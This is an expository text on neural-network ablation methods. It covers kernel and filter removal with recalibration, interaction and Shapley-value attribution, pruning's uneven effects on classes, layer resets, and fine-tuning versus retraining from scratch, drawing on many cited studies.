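Suppose an intact network scores 92%. Removing half the kernels in layer A lowers the score to 35%, and removing half in layer B lowers it to 48%. After recalibration, the scores are 86% and 52%. Layer A looks more sensitive before recalibration, with a loss of 57 points against 44, but layer B looks more sensitive afterward, with a loss of 40 points against 6. Disturbed signal levels caused 51 of the 57 points lost in layer A, and the layer's remaining kernels carry nearly everything the network needs. In layer B, recalibration recovers only 4 of the 44 points. The other 40 could come from lost information or from later weights that cannot use what is left.

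The recalibrated curve describes a network whose channel levels have been readjusted, usually in every layer after the damaged one. The raw curve remains the right measure of how the damaged network performs without this readjustment. Recalibrating one normalisation step at a time, or only the means and not the variances, can show where the disturbance arose and what kind it was. If recalibration reverses the order of two layers' sensitivity, the difference in their raw sensitivity is not evidence about which layer contributes more to the network's function.

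## Checking whether a tolerant layer is unused or only redundant

A flat sensitivity curve needs a further check. If a layer loses half its kernels and accuracy stays the same, the network may not have used those kernels, or it may have used them but had others that could take over. The difference matters for locating a function, because a layer whose kernels can replace one another may do essential work even though no small removal affects accuracy.

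### Two kernels with 80 points at stake

Suppose a ten-class network has an accuracy of 90%, and the 80 points above chance all depend on two kernels, A and B. If either kernel is enough to maintain that accuracy, removing just one has no effect, but removing both lowers accuracy by 80 points. If the network needs both kernels, accuracy falls by 80 points whether A, B or both are removed.

The interaction between the kernels is the joint loss minus the sum of the single losses:

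I(A, B) = L(A and B) − L(A) − L(B)

When either kernel is enough, the drop from removing both minus the drops from removing each alone is 80 − 0 − 0 = +80. When the network needs both, it is 80 − 80 − 80 = −80. The table also includes a case in which each kernel contributes 40 points regardless of the other, and one in which the network uses neither kernel and the 80 points depend on something else.

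| Case | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction | Shapley value of each kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 80 | +80 | 40 |
| Both are necessary | 80 | 80 | 80 | −80 | 40 |
| Independent | 40 | 40 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Neither is used | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one kernel at a time gives the same result whether the kernels are redundant or unused. Distinguishing the two cases requires removing several kernels together.

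Two kernels can be redundant even if they detect different features, such as fur and ears. Suppose the right class scores 3 points above the runner-up, and the two kernels each add 2 points to that lead. Removing either kernel leaves the right class 1 point ahead, so the network's answer is still correct, but removing both puts it 1 point behind.

Accuracy can also distort the interaction, because it stops falling at about chance. If removing either of two kernels alone lowers accuracy by 60 points, removing both cannot lower it by 120 when the intact network is only 80 points above chance. The interaction is then −40 or lower, even if the kernels work independently. Calculating the interaction from the training loss as well avoids this.

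### Sharing out the credit

The last column of the table gives each kernel's Shapley value, a measure that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. To calculate it, start with both kernels removed, put them back one at a time, and record how much accuracy each one adds when it returns. Then average over every possible order. For kernel i among n kernels,

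φᵢ = average over all n! orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of kernels restored before kernel i, and v is the accuracy above chance when only the kernels in the brackets are present.

If either kernel is enough on its own, the first one restored adds 80 points and the second adds nothing. If the network needs both, the first adds nothing and the second adds 80. Each kernel is restored first in one of the two orders, so its average contribution is 40 points in both cases.

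*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) lists the properties that, together, only this formula satisfies. The values add up to the network's total performance. A component that never changes performance gets a value of zero, and two interchangeable components get equal values. If a performance measure is the sum of two others, a component's value for it is the sum of its values for those two.

Shapley values therefore separate unused kernels from redundant ones (0 versus 40 in the example), but they do not distinguish redundancy from joint necessity. Reporting the single-removal losses as well helps separate those two cases. If a kernel's Shapley value is 40, a single-removal loss of 0 means that another kernel can substitute for it, while a loss of 80 means that it works only together with another kernel.

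### Shapley values in real networks

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced Shapley values to lesion studies in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. Their method, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, calculates each element's contribution from experiments that damage several elements at once. They tested it on a model of a biological neural system and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated brain regions. Their follow-up, *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006), notes that earlier versions required full knowledge of the network's performance, or at least an approximation of it, which is difficult because even twenty elements have about a million combinations of intact and damaged elements.

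Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and joint damage in a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The intact network scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random play. They estimated Shapley values, which average an element's contribution over different combinations of damage, by sampling 1,000 random orders and testing the resulting combinations, about 70,000 for neurons and connections together. Neuron 0 ranked first by Shapley value, although removing it alone did almost no harm.

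Neuron 0's connections show why single removals are a poor guide to this network. When neuron 0 wins the competition between actions, the player does nothing. An input from another neuron excites neuron 0, and a connection from neuron 0 to itself holds its activity down. Cutting the self-connection alone did more damage than any other single cut, because the player froze. Cutting the exciting input as well restored the score. Neuroscientists call this a Sprague effect and first described it in cats whose behaviour returned towards normal after a second brain lesion.

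In a simplified version, removing the self-connection causes a loss of 80 points, while removing the input alone or both together causes no loss. The interaction is −80, the same as for two kernels that the network needs together, but the Shapley values are 40 for the self-connection and −40 for the input. A negative interaction can therefore also mean that one component counteracts another. Fakhar and Hilgetag define the interaction from contributions instead of losses, which reverses the sign, so redundancy is negative in their results.

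Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a large convolutional ImageNet classifier. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its mean over a set of images, and did not retrain the network. Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. The top 100 filters were more common in early layers than in late ones.

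Two shortcuts made this practical. Once so few filters remain that the network is nearly useless, the method counts any further change as zero. It also stops sampling a filter as soon as it is clear whether that filter belongs in the top 100. In SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the second shortcut reduced the number of samples from around 100,000 per filter to under 10,000 for most filters. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the slower method's ranking.

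Shapley values calculated over a whole network can make a redundant layer look unused. Suppose a tolerant layer has 64 filters, any ten of which are enough, and the network falls to chance accuracy once it has lost a random 20% of all its filters. The layer still has about 51 filters at that point, so its losses have not affected accuracy, and later losses make no difference because accuracy is already at chance. All 64 filters therefore get values near zero. If the random orders cover only this layer's filters and the rest of the network stays intact, each filter gets an equal share of the 80 points of accuracy, or 1.25.

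Ghorbani and Zou also trained a SqueezeNet with filter dropout, which switches filters off at random during training and so discourages the network from relying on any one of them. The network could then lose almost half its filters, starting with the lowest-valued, with little harm. It also held up better than the ordinary version when it lost important filters, although removing the top 30 still ruined its performance.

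### Removing from the bottom and from the top

A less demanding way to tell whether a tolerant layer is unused or redundant is to rank its components and remove them from each end of the ranking in turn. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) found one layer of each kind in a fully connected CIFAR-10 classifier with four hidden layers, where the components are single neurons instead of filters. They ranked each layer's neurons by how much knowing whether a neuron is active helps predict the image's class, and averaged the results over 35 trained copies of the network.

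| Hidden layer | Neurons | Enough for almost full accuracy | Removal that destroyed classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 250 | About 70 | The top 70 or so |
| Fourth | 500 | 100 | The top 250 or so |

The third layer can lose 72% of its neurons and the fourth 80% when the lowest-ranked are removed first, but the layers respond differently when the highest-ranked are removed first. In the third, the other 180 neurons could not replace the top 70, and activity measurements suggest that most of those 180 never switched on. In the fourth, the network could still classify to some extent without the 100 neurons that were enough by themselves, so other neurons must have been able to do at least part of their work.

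Amjad and colleagues point out that ranking neurons individually can be misleading. Two neurons that always have the same output both rank high, though the network could do without one of them. If an image's class depends on whether exactly one of two neurons is active, each neuron alone may be useless for predicting the class, so both rank low even though the network needs them.

Whether a tolerant layer is unused or redundant can depend on how the network was trained. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, with and without a penalty on large weights, and ranked the neurons by Shapley value. With the penalty, removing the bottom 160 neurons had no effect and removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to chance, so the bottom 160 could not replace the top 40. Without the penalty, removing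 the bottom 160 did slight harm, but they could partly replace the top 40, since accuracy was still 50% when those were removed. Cugu and Akbas trained with one of these penalties (L1), so many of the kernels they could remove may have been unused rather than redundant.

Dixit and colleagues also tested Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose layers each contain eight sub-networks called experts. In the first layer, removing seven of the experts together made no significant difference, but removing the eighth reduced average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%. They take this as a sign that the experts are redundant, but the seven could instead be unused. Removing all eight would help to distinguish the two. If accuracy again falls by about 16%, the seven do nothing for these tasks, and if it falls by much more, they were partly compensating for the loss of the eighth.

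*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that removing pairs of units did more damage than the sum of their separate removals. This positive interaction is a sign of redundancy. The network had two hidden layers, of 20 and 10 units. Removing a single unit from the first layer reduced performance by up to 44.5 points, but four units in that layer had so little effect that the experimenters called them top candidates for pruning. If these four also interact positively, removing them together would do more damage than their individual effects suggest. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* that, because of such redundancy, removing single units can make an important property look unimportant.

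### When removal makes a component look dispensable

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works out when removing a component hides its role. The theory covers networks that add their components' outputs to a running total and choose between two answers by the sign of a final score. Khemais compares removal with activation patching, which replaces a component's value on one input with its value on another.

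If three components each contribute −0.5 to the score on input B and +1 on input A, and the rest of the network adds 0.5 in both cases, the scores are −1 for B and 3.5 for A. Removing one component changes B's score to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Removing all three changes it to +0.5 and reverses the answer. Patching in the value from input A for just one component also changes B's score to +0.5, so each component can reverse the answer by itself even though removing it alone does not.

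Removal measures how much a component contributes on the current input (0.5 here), while patching measures how much that contribution differs between the two inputs (1.5 here). Khemais proves that neither quantity bounds the other, so a harmless removal does not show that a component is unimportant.

The experiments used small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each network received a list of keys and values, then a query, and had to return the right value. Some queries contained the key itself, and others contained a substitute that the network first had to translate back into the key. Khemais removed the components that distinguished the two kinds of query and compared the errors with the theory's predictions.

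Several of these predictions failed. The theory assumes that removing one component leaves the others' outputs unchanged. Among the first 14 combinations of removed components, a cut-off on the size of the departure from this assumption cleanly separated the combinations that the theory described well from those it did not. When Khemais applied the same cut-off to all 39 combinations, nine were on the wrong side. Larger departures still tended to go with worse predictions (a rank correlation of −0.83). The theory also gives a condition that guarantees the network will give the same kind of answer to both kinds of query after a removal. The condition held in only 10% of cases, although that outcome occurred in 44.5%.

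In one network, removing a single component made the network translate keys unnecessarily on 93% of the relevant inputs. Removing a second component as well reversed the error, so the network failed to translate on 97.7% of the inputs that needed it. In the idealised theory, two removals that both meet its conditions must produce the same error.

A convolutional filter sums the outputs of its kernels before normalisation and ReLU, as the theory requires. The theory should therefore fit best for kernels in the same filter, and less well when one damaged layer feeds another. The reversal is a reason to test smaller sets as well as the largest one, even in other kinds of network.

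### What overall accuracy misses

Removing kernels together can damage one class and still look harmless, because accuracy averages over all classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, failing on every image of one class lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Ghorbani and Zou found sets of 40 filters whose removal badly damaged Inception-v3's recognition of one class, such as zebras, but left its overall performance intact.

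Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, examined whether pruning harms some ImageNet classes and images more than others. They trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 for each level of pruning and removed the smallest weights gradually during training, so the networks could adapt. For each class, they tested whether accuracy had changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy. They also counted the images for which the most common answer among the pruned copies differed from that among the unpruned copies.

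| Treatment | Accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Images with a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights stored at 16-bit precision | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

Halving the number of weights lowered overall accuracy by less than a percentage point, but accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 classes changed significantly relative to the average. Some classes improved, though the average loss was far larger than the average gain.

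Some of these differences would appear without pruning. With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance level, chance alone would flag about 50. Storing weights at 16-bit precision barely affects accuracy, yet it led to 58 flagged classes and changed the answer on 2,019 images. Removing 30% of the weights had only slightly more effect. The evidence that pruning harms performance unevenly is strong when 70% or 90% of the weights are removed. At 50%, it depends on the number of flagged classes, because the number of changed images is only slightly higher than with 16-bit weights.

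The affected images were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of images. Of the affected ones, 59% showed several objects that could each justify a label, compared with 40% of the others. Labeling also required a choice between similar classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab, for 44% of the affected images, compared with 9% of the others.

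Pruned networks were also more sensitive to blur, noise and fog, and to natural photographs that tend to mislead classifiers. Weights that seem unused on ordinary test images may therefore matter on harder ones. A flat curve shows only that the network can do without the removed kernels on the images tested.

Removing filters without retraining can also affect classes unevenly. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained three small networks, each with three convolutional layers of 64 filters, and measured the effect of removing a random half of a layer's filters, repeated over 100 draws. In a network that recognised handwritten Japanese characters with 95.3% accuracy, damage to the first layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 points on one class and only 0.4 on another. With ten equally common classes, the larger loss alone lowers overall accuracy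 by just 3.1 points. Meyes and colleagues suggest that these differences arise because some classes take up more of the network's capacity, or because the network represents some classes more redundantly.

### Joint removal within a layer

An ordinary layer scan already removes kernels or filters jointly, but it can easily miss redundancy in small groups. If two of a layer's 64 filters can replace each other, removing a random half of the filters takes out both in about 25% of draws. If any one of five filters is enough to do the job, the removed half includes all five in about 3% of draws, so a scan with ten draws would usually miss the redundancy.

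A more direct test takes four steps:

1. Remove kernels from the tolerant layer in ranked order until accuracy has fallen by, say, one point. The removed kernels are the spare set.
2. Put the spare set back and remove all the other kernels instead. If accuracy holds up, the spare set can do their work.
3. If accuracy collapses, the spare set may still be able to replace some of the others. Remove random parts of the others, both with and without the spare set in place, and calculate the interaction.
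4. Repeat the measurements after recalibration, and record the loss and the accuracy for each class.

Suppose removing the spare set lowers accuracy by 1 point and removing a quarter of the other kernels lowers it by 7. If removing both lowers it by 8, the interaction is zero, and there is no sign that the spare set was substituting for that quarter. If removing both lowers it by 52, the interaction is +44, and the spare set was probably substituting for it. Recalibration matters because removing both can weaken a signal more than removing either alone, and outdated batch-normalisation statistics could then produce a positive interaction even if no kernel had a substitute.

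Another useful check compares the harm from removing a group of similar kernels with the harm from removing a random group of the same size from the same layer. If removing the similar kernels does more harm, they could probably replace one another.

### Joint removal across layers

Other layers can substitute for a whole layer, especially in a residual network. Veit and colleagues' ResNet-110 tolerated the loss of almost any one block but performed worse when ten were removed, so removing one block without harm does not show that the block is unused.

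Removing the spare sets of two tolerant layers at once tests whether the layers substitute for each other. The interaction is the joint loss minus the sum of the two single losses. Thirteen layers make 78 pairs, and the 54 blocks of ResNet-110 make 1,431. If each mean loss has a standard error of 1.9 points and the draws are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 3.3 points. Using the same random draws for the single and joint removals usually reduces this error. Resetting several layers together also tests for substitution, but it damages the network in a different way.

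Testing layers in pairs cannot reveal a group of three or more layers in which any one is enough. If each of 13 layers has one set of kernels that seems spare, a researcher can test all 8,192 combinations of removals. Larger searches require sampling, because 54 blocks give about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ combinations, and a single layer with 4,096 kernels has 8.4 million pairs of kernels.

The most efficient first test is to remove the spare sets of all the tolerant layers together, since this can replace many separate tests. If accuracy holds, there is no sign of redundancy among the layers. If it falls, the next step is to split the layers into two groups and test each. If removing either group's spare sets alone does no harm but removing both does, layers in one group were substituting for layers in the other. It also helps to test a few random combinations, because one removal can undo the harm of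 another, as it did in the Space Invaders network.

Removing the 13 spare sets one after another in a random order takes 13 tests and gives one estimate of every layer's contribution. If a layer's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 20 points, averaging over 100 random orders estimates its Shapley value with a standard error of 2 points. This takes 1,300 tests, or fewer if testing in each order stops once accuracy reaches chance.

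The analysis should keep the individual results as well as the average. If removing a layer's spare set lowers accuracy only a little early in a removal order but a lot once other layers are damaged, those layers were substituting for it. If the removal lowers accuracy a lot early and only a little later, either the layers depend on each other or accuracy had already fallen too low to drop much further.

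## Comparing removal with resetting and retraining

Removing part of a trained network and training a new network without that part can give very different results. In *Beyond receptive fields*, Tian (2026) deleted eight of the nine blocks from a trained network that labels stretches of DNA, and accuracy fell by 35 points. A new network trained with only the first block scored 4 points below the full network.

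The two tests measure different things, so these results don't conflict. Researchers also use three other tests, which keep some or all of the remaining trained weights.

| Intervention | What happens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The component goes, and all other weights stay the same | Does this trained network rely on the component? |
| Reset | The layer gets back the weights it had before training | Did training put anything here that the network needs? |
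| Fresh random weights | The layer gets new random weights of the same kind | Do the exact starting values matter? |
| Fine-tuning after removal | The surviving weights train further | Can the rest of the network take over? |
| Retraining from scratch | A new network without the component trains from random weights | Does a network need the component at all to do the task? |

### Resetting a layer

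Let W₀ be a layer's weights before training and Δ the change that training made, so the trained weights are W₀ + Δ. Removing all the layer's kernels sets the weights to zero. Resetting the layer sets them to W₀, which removes only Δ. Drawing new random weights also removes Δ, but it replaces W₀ with values the other layers never trained with.

Suppose a unit with two inputs starts with the weights (0.5, −0.5) and ends training with (0.6, −0.4). For the input (2, 1), the trained unit outputs 0.8. Resetting it to its starting weights changes the output to 0.5, so the next layer receives a similar signal. With the fresh weights (−0.5, 0.5), the unit gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero.

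Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, applied both tests to a small network that classifies MNIST digits. It had three fully connected layers of 256 units, followed by a classification layer. Replacing any one layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting one layer to the random weights it had before training greatly reduced accuracy only when it was the first layer. The network still worked with any one of the other layers reset, provided the rest kept their trained weights.

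The network therefore still needs a layer that tolerates a reset, because that layer passes on signals in the form that later layers were trained to use. The layer can do this without its own training.

Zhang and colleagues considered whether the first layer was sensitive only because it had received larger updates. They rejected this explanation because sensitivity dropped abruptly after the first layer rather than gradually. How far a layer's weights moved during training also had no obvious connection with its sensitivity. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, a 2019 study, describes the same pattern in image classifiers, whose later layers had often changed a lot but still tolerated a reset.

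Width and task difficulty mattered more. As Zhang and colleagues made the fully connected networks wider, the layers above the first became more tolerant of resets. The trend was weaker on CIFAR-10, which is harder than MNIST. They conclude that a large network trained on an easy task relies on only a few critical layers. They call a layer critical if resetting it stops the network from working. They called the other layers "ambient" in 2019 and "robust" in the 2022 journal version.

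### Resets in convolutional networks

In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers were sensitive to resets and the late ones were robust. This partly matches the removal scans, in which VGG-16's late layers tolerated the removal of most of their filters. But removing every filter from any VGG layer reduces accuracy to chance, whereas resetting a late layer does little harm. The network needs some signal from the late layer, and an untrained layer can provide it.

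In ResNets, the sensitive layers were spread through the network. Zhang and colleagues compare each stage to a small network with its sensitive layers at the start, where the shortcut changes the size of the feature maps. Resetting many of the other blocks, or giving them fresh random weights, did little harm, probably because the shortcut carries most of the signal. On ImageNet, more blocks were sensitive, particularly in smaller networks such as ResNet-18.

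The next table gives error rates. For the reset column, Zhang and colleagues reset every block except the first in each stage, one at a time, and averaged the results. For the last two columns, they trained new networks with all of those blocks either frozen at their starting weights or left out.

| Network and images | Intact | One block reset | Blocks frozen at their starting weights | Blocks missing |
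|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 8.87% | 9.21% | 9.23% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 32.78% | 33.84% | 36.03% | 41.50% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

The last column has one value for each set of images because all three networks shrink to the same four blocks. A standard ResNet-152 has 50 blocks, and leaving out 46 of them lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.7 points. On ImageNet, leaving them out lowered accuracy by almost 10 points, but keeping them untrained lowered it by only 4. Zhang and colleagues infer that random, untrained layers are useful on the harder task. That holds for the two deeper networks, but ResNet-50 did worse with the untrained blocks than without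 them.

The effects of the single-layer resets in the table can't be added up to predict what happens when several layers are reset together. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the robust layers at once, performance was poor in both the fully connected networks and the deeper ResNets. Choosing the layers more carefully helped. By resetting every other layer, they could reset up to about half of the network at once, possibly because the trained layers in between corrected part of the distortion. The failure of the joint reset also shows that the upper layers of the MNIST network, as a group, had learned something necessary, so the first layer had not learned everything that mattered.

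The networks in these main experiments had no batch normalisation, so outdated means and variances cannot explain which layers failed. The patterns remained clear in versions with it. Oddly, in some ResNet-50 versions, resetting a layer to its weights after one pass through the training images did more harm than resetting it to its weights from before training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early training makes large changes which later training partly reverses.

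Sensitivity to resets is not a fixed property of an architecture either, as the fifty ResNet-50 models described earlier showed.

### Letting the rest of the network take over

Li and colleagues could remove about 60% of the filters from each late layer of their VGG-16 without lowering its accuracy, and almost 90% if they then retrained the network. The additional filters had contributed to the original network's accuracy, since removing them lowered it, but retraining let the remaining filters compensate. The retraining took 40 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images, a quarter of the original training. Li and colleagues warn that a network may never regain its accuracy if it loses filters from sensitive layers.

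Recovery is weak evidence that the removed filters were the least important. Mittal and colleagues (2018) found that removing filters at random can work as well as using more sophisticated rules, as Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) note in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*. Mittal and colleagues took a VGG-16 that classified 69.9% of ImageNet test images correctly and removed filters from one layer after another, fine-tuning along the way. When the final fine-tuning used a tenth of the training images, the network reached 65.0% after losing a random 25% of the filters in each layer and 56.9% after losing 50%. When it used all the training images, the network reached 67.0% after losing a random half of its filters, compared with 67.6% after losing the half with the smallest norms.

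Retraining only the fully connected layers of the pruned network gave an accuracy of 8%, while retraining only the convolutional layers gave 66.2%, almost as high as retraining the whole network. Retraining only the layers adjacent to each pruned layer gave 57.9%. The network recovered through changes spread over many convolutional layers, so there is no reason to think that the lost function had simply moved to the adjacent layers.

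### Training the smaller network from scratch

A pruned network that recovers still has most of its old weights. To test whether those weights matter, researchers can train the same reduced architecture from new random weights. When Li and colleagues did this, the new networks did worse than the fine-tuned ones. Li and colleagues thought this may indicate that small networks are hard to train.

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same reduced architectures and got the opposite result. They trained the new networks either for the same number of passes through the images as the large network or with about the same amount of computation. Matching the computation allows more passes because a smaller network needs less computation for each one. For example, the pruned VGG-16 does 34% fewer operations, so it could train for about 243 passes instead of 160. The table shows accuracy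 on CIFAR-10.

| Pruned network | Li and colleagues: fine-tuned | Li and colleagues: from scratch | Liu and colleagues: fine-tuned | From scratch, same passes | From scratch, same computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.40% | 93.12% | 93.41% | 93.62% | 93.78% |
| ResNet-56 | 93.06% | 91.31% | 92.67% | 92.54% | 93.05% |
| ResNet-110 | 93.30% | 92.94% | 92.69% | 92.89% | 93.60% |

Most of the differences in Liu and colleagues' results are a few tenths of a point, but they still undermine the idea that the surviving filters were special. On ImageNet, two pruned versions of ResNet-34 scored 73.0% and 72.9% when trained from scratch with the larger budget, and 72.6% and 72.3% when fine-tuned. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons trained the networks from scratch with too little computation or poorly chosen settings.

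Removing single weights instead of filters gave a different result. A ResNet-50 with 60% of its convolutional weights removed reached 76.1% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, but only 74.9% when trained from scratch with the larger budget.

Liu and colleagues also tested the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a smaller one whose particular starting weights make it train well. The test combines resetting with retraining: the surviving weights are returned to their starting values and trained again. When the researchers removed filters, the original starting values worked no better than new random ones. When they removed 80% of a ResNet-50's individual weights and retrained at a low learning rate (the size of the steps taken in training), the original values gave 90.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 89.7% for new ones. At the usual higher rate, both gave about 91.8%.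 Exact starting values can therefore make almost no difference when the whole network is retrained, even though they can be crucial to a layer whose neighbours stay fixed.

Training from scratch supports one finding of layer scans, that some layers need more of their channels than others. Liu and colleagues pruned 60% of VGG-16's channels with a method that sets how many each layer keeps by comparing channels across the whole network. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, the second layer kept all 64 of its channels, the first kept 39, and the eleventh kept 48 of 512. This resembles Li and colleagues' scan, in which the layers just after the first were sensitive and the late ones tolerant. New VGG networks built to such proportions and trained from scratch reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the parameters that evenly thinned networks needed. The uneven need for width therefore does not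 depend on one set of trained weights. In ResNets, the same kind of pruning often thinned the stages almost evenly and brought no clear advantage.

### What later work changed

The claim that inherited weights have no value depended heavily on how Liu and colleagues fine-tuned. They used the lowest learning rate from the large network's training, which was common practice at the time. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Isometry*, argue that this rate was far too low. They cite earlier findings that raising the initial rate from 0.001 to 0.01 can improve a pruned ResNet-34's ImageNet accuracy by more than a point, which is more than the gap Liu and colleagues had found. Wang and colleagues report that, with better rates, pruning filters by L1 norm and fine-tuning beat training from scratch at every pruning level they tried.

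Their explanation is that pruning leaves a network hard to train further. They measured how strongly small changes in the input affect the output, using the average singular value of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of those effects. Networks train most easily when the singular values are close to 1, and pruning lowered the average. Fine-tuning can restore it, but this takes longer at a low learning rate.

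They demonstrated this on a seven-layer MNIST network with no nonlinear functions, because such a network can be repaired exactly. The intact network scored 92.8%. After they removed 90% of its units, 90 passes of fine-tuning brought it to only 87.6% at the low learning rate and 87.8% at the high one. With 900 passes at the low rate, it still reached only 90.4%. But the same reduced network reached 92.8% when trained from scratch, so it had enough units for the task. It also reached 92.7% in 90 passes of fine-tuning if they first adjusted the surviving weights to restore the singular values. A network that fails to recover may therefore have enough units for the task but be hard to train from the weights that remain after removal.

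*Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) similarly concludes that the argument that pruning has no value fails if researchers are allowed to fine-tune at a higher learning rate, but otherwise mostly holds. In the comparisons in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023), fine-tuning generally beats training from scratch, by a wide margin on ImageNet. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that several newer methods also beat training from scratch, especially those that adapt the weights and the choice of what to prune together. By contrast, *Out-of-the-box channel pruned networks* (2020) removed channels at random and found that new random weights did as well as inherited ones or better at every level of pruning.

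Network size probably explains some of the disagreement. *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist* (2020) reports that fine-tuning a pruned MobileNetV2, a network designed to be small, beat training it from scratch by a large margin. The paper suggests that VGG and ResNet are large enough to have ample capacity even after pruning, so they can relearn the task from any starting point. The amount of training also matters. *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (2020) accounts for this by training its randomly reinitialized networks for as long as the original training and later retraining combined.

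The most recent evidence comes from language models. *Small LLMs* (2026) trained a model with the Llama-3.1-8B architecture on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), pruned it, and retrained it on 50 billion more. Networks pruned by removing individual weights still outperformed networks trained from scratch, even when those were trained on all 250 billion tokens. The paper attributes much of the advantage to the inherited weights' values, in addition to the pattern of which weights survived. This agrees with the exception Liu and colleagues reported for removing individual weights on ImageNet.

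The dispute matters less for locating a network's function than it does for engineering. If a reduced network trained from random weights does about as well as the fine-tuned one, the task does not require the removed filters. If the fine-tuned network does better, its remaining weights contain something useful that the new network did not learn in the time available. Neither outcome shows what the removed filters did in the original network.

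### When removal takes away more than the component

Removing a component can make it seem responsible for the effect of losing something else, as Tian's DNA network illustrates. The network takes a sequence of 4,096 positions and predicts which of two populations each position comes from. Its convolutions are dilated, meaning that each kernel reads positions spaced some distance apart. The spacing doubles from block to block, so each added block widens the stretch of input that an output can depend on, from 9 positions with one block to 2,049 with all nine. A researcher might delete blocks two to nine to find out how much this wider stretch contributes.

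However, distant positions can influence an output through normalisation as well as through convolutions. Some kinds of normalisation rescale values as batch normalisation does, but compute the mean and standard deviation from the current input, over its whole length (and, in some versions, over several channels too), so every position affects every other. Adding the same amount to every value leaves the output unchanged, so the combined influence of all the other values on a position's output must be equal and opposite to that of the position's own value. In Tian's network, any one distant value has only about 0.00003 times as much influence as the position's own value, so changing one position at a time would wrongly suggest that distant positions don't matter.

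This summary of the whole sequence is useful when labels come in long runs. In Tian's simulated data, the label changed about 0.3 times per sequence on average, so most sequences had a single label. On the easiest version of the task, a one-block network scored 96.3% when it normalised along the sequence and 72.3% when it normalised each position separately.

Deleting blocks two to nine also deletes their normalisation layers. The remaining block has its own normalisation layer, but its weights were never trained to supply the summary without the others. A one-block network trained from scratch does learn to do this. Averaged over five levels of difficulty, performance fell by 35.1 points with deletion and 4.2 points with retraining, a ratio of 8.3. On real human DNA from the 1000 Genomes Project, it fell by 29.2 and 1.8 points, a ratio of 16.1.

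To check that normalisation was responsible, Tian changed only the values used to compute the mean and variance, keeping the task, architecture and random seeds the same.

| Normalisation | Summary of the whole sequence at test time | Points lost by deletion | Points lost by retraining without the blocks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 42.5 | 37.4 | 1.1 |
| Each position separately | No | 43.7 | 37.4 | 1.2 |
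| Batch normalisation | No | 46.6 | 36.9 | 1.3 |
| Instance normalisation (along the sequence) | Yes | 41.7 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Group normalisation (along the sequence and over channels) | Yes | 41.0 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

Deletion causes about the same loss in every row, but the loss after retraining varies because networks without a summary need the wider view. This is strong evidence for Tian's explanation, since adaptation during retraining would have reduced the loss in all five rows. The exact ratios are less certain. Each result comes from three trained networks, and the 1.8-point loss on real DNA has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the ratio of 16.1 could easily have been much larger or smaller.

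Deletion also exaggerated how much reliance on the blocks increases with task difficulty. When Tian deleted a smaller group of long-range blocks, the network kept 79% of its above-chance accuracy on the easiest task and 28% on the hardest. Networks trained without those blocks kept 97% and 90%. Deletion alone would therefore suggest that hard tasks depend heavily on long-range convolutions, even though new networks performed nearly as well without them.

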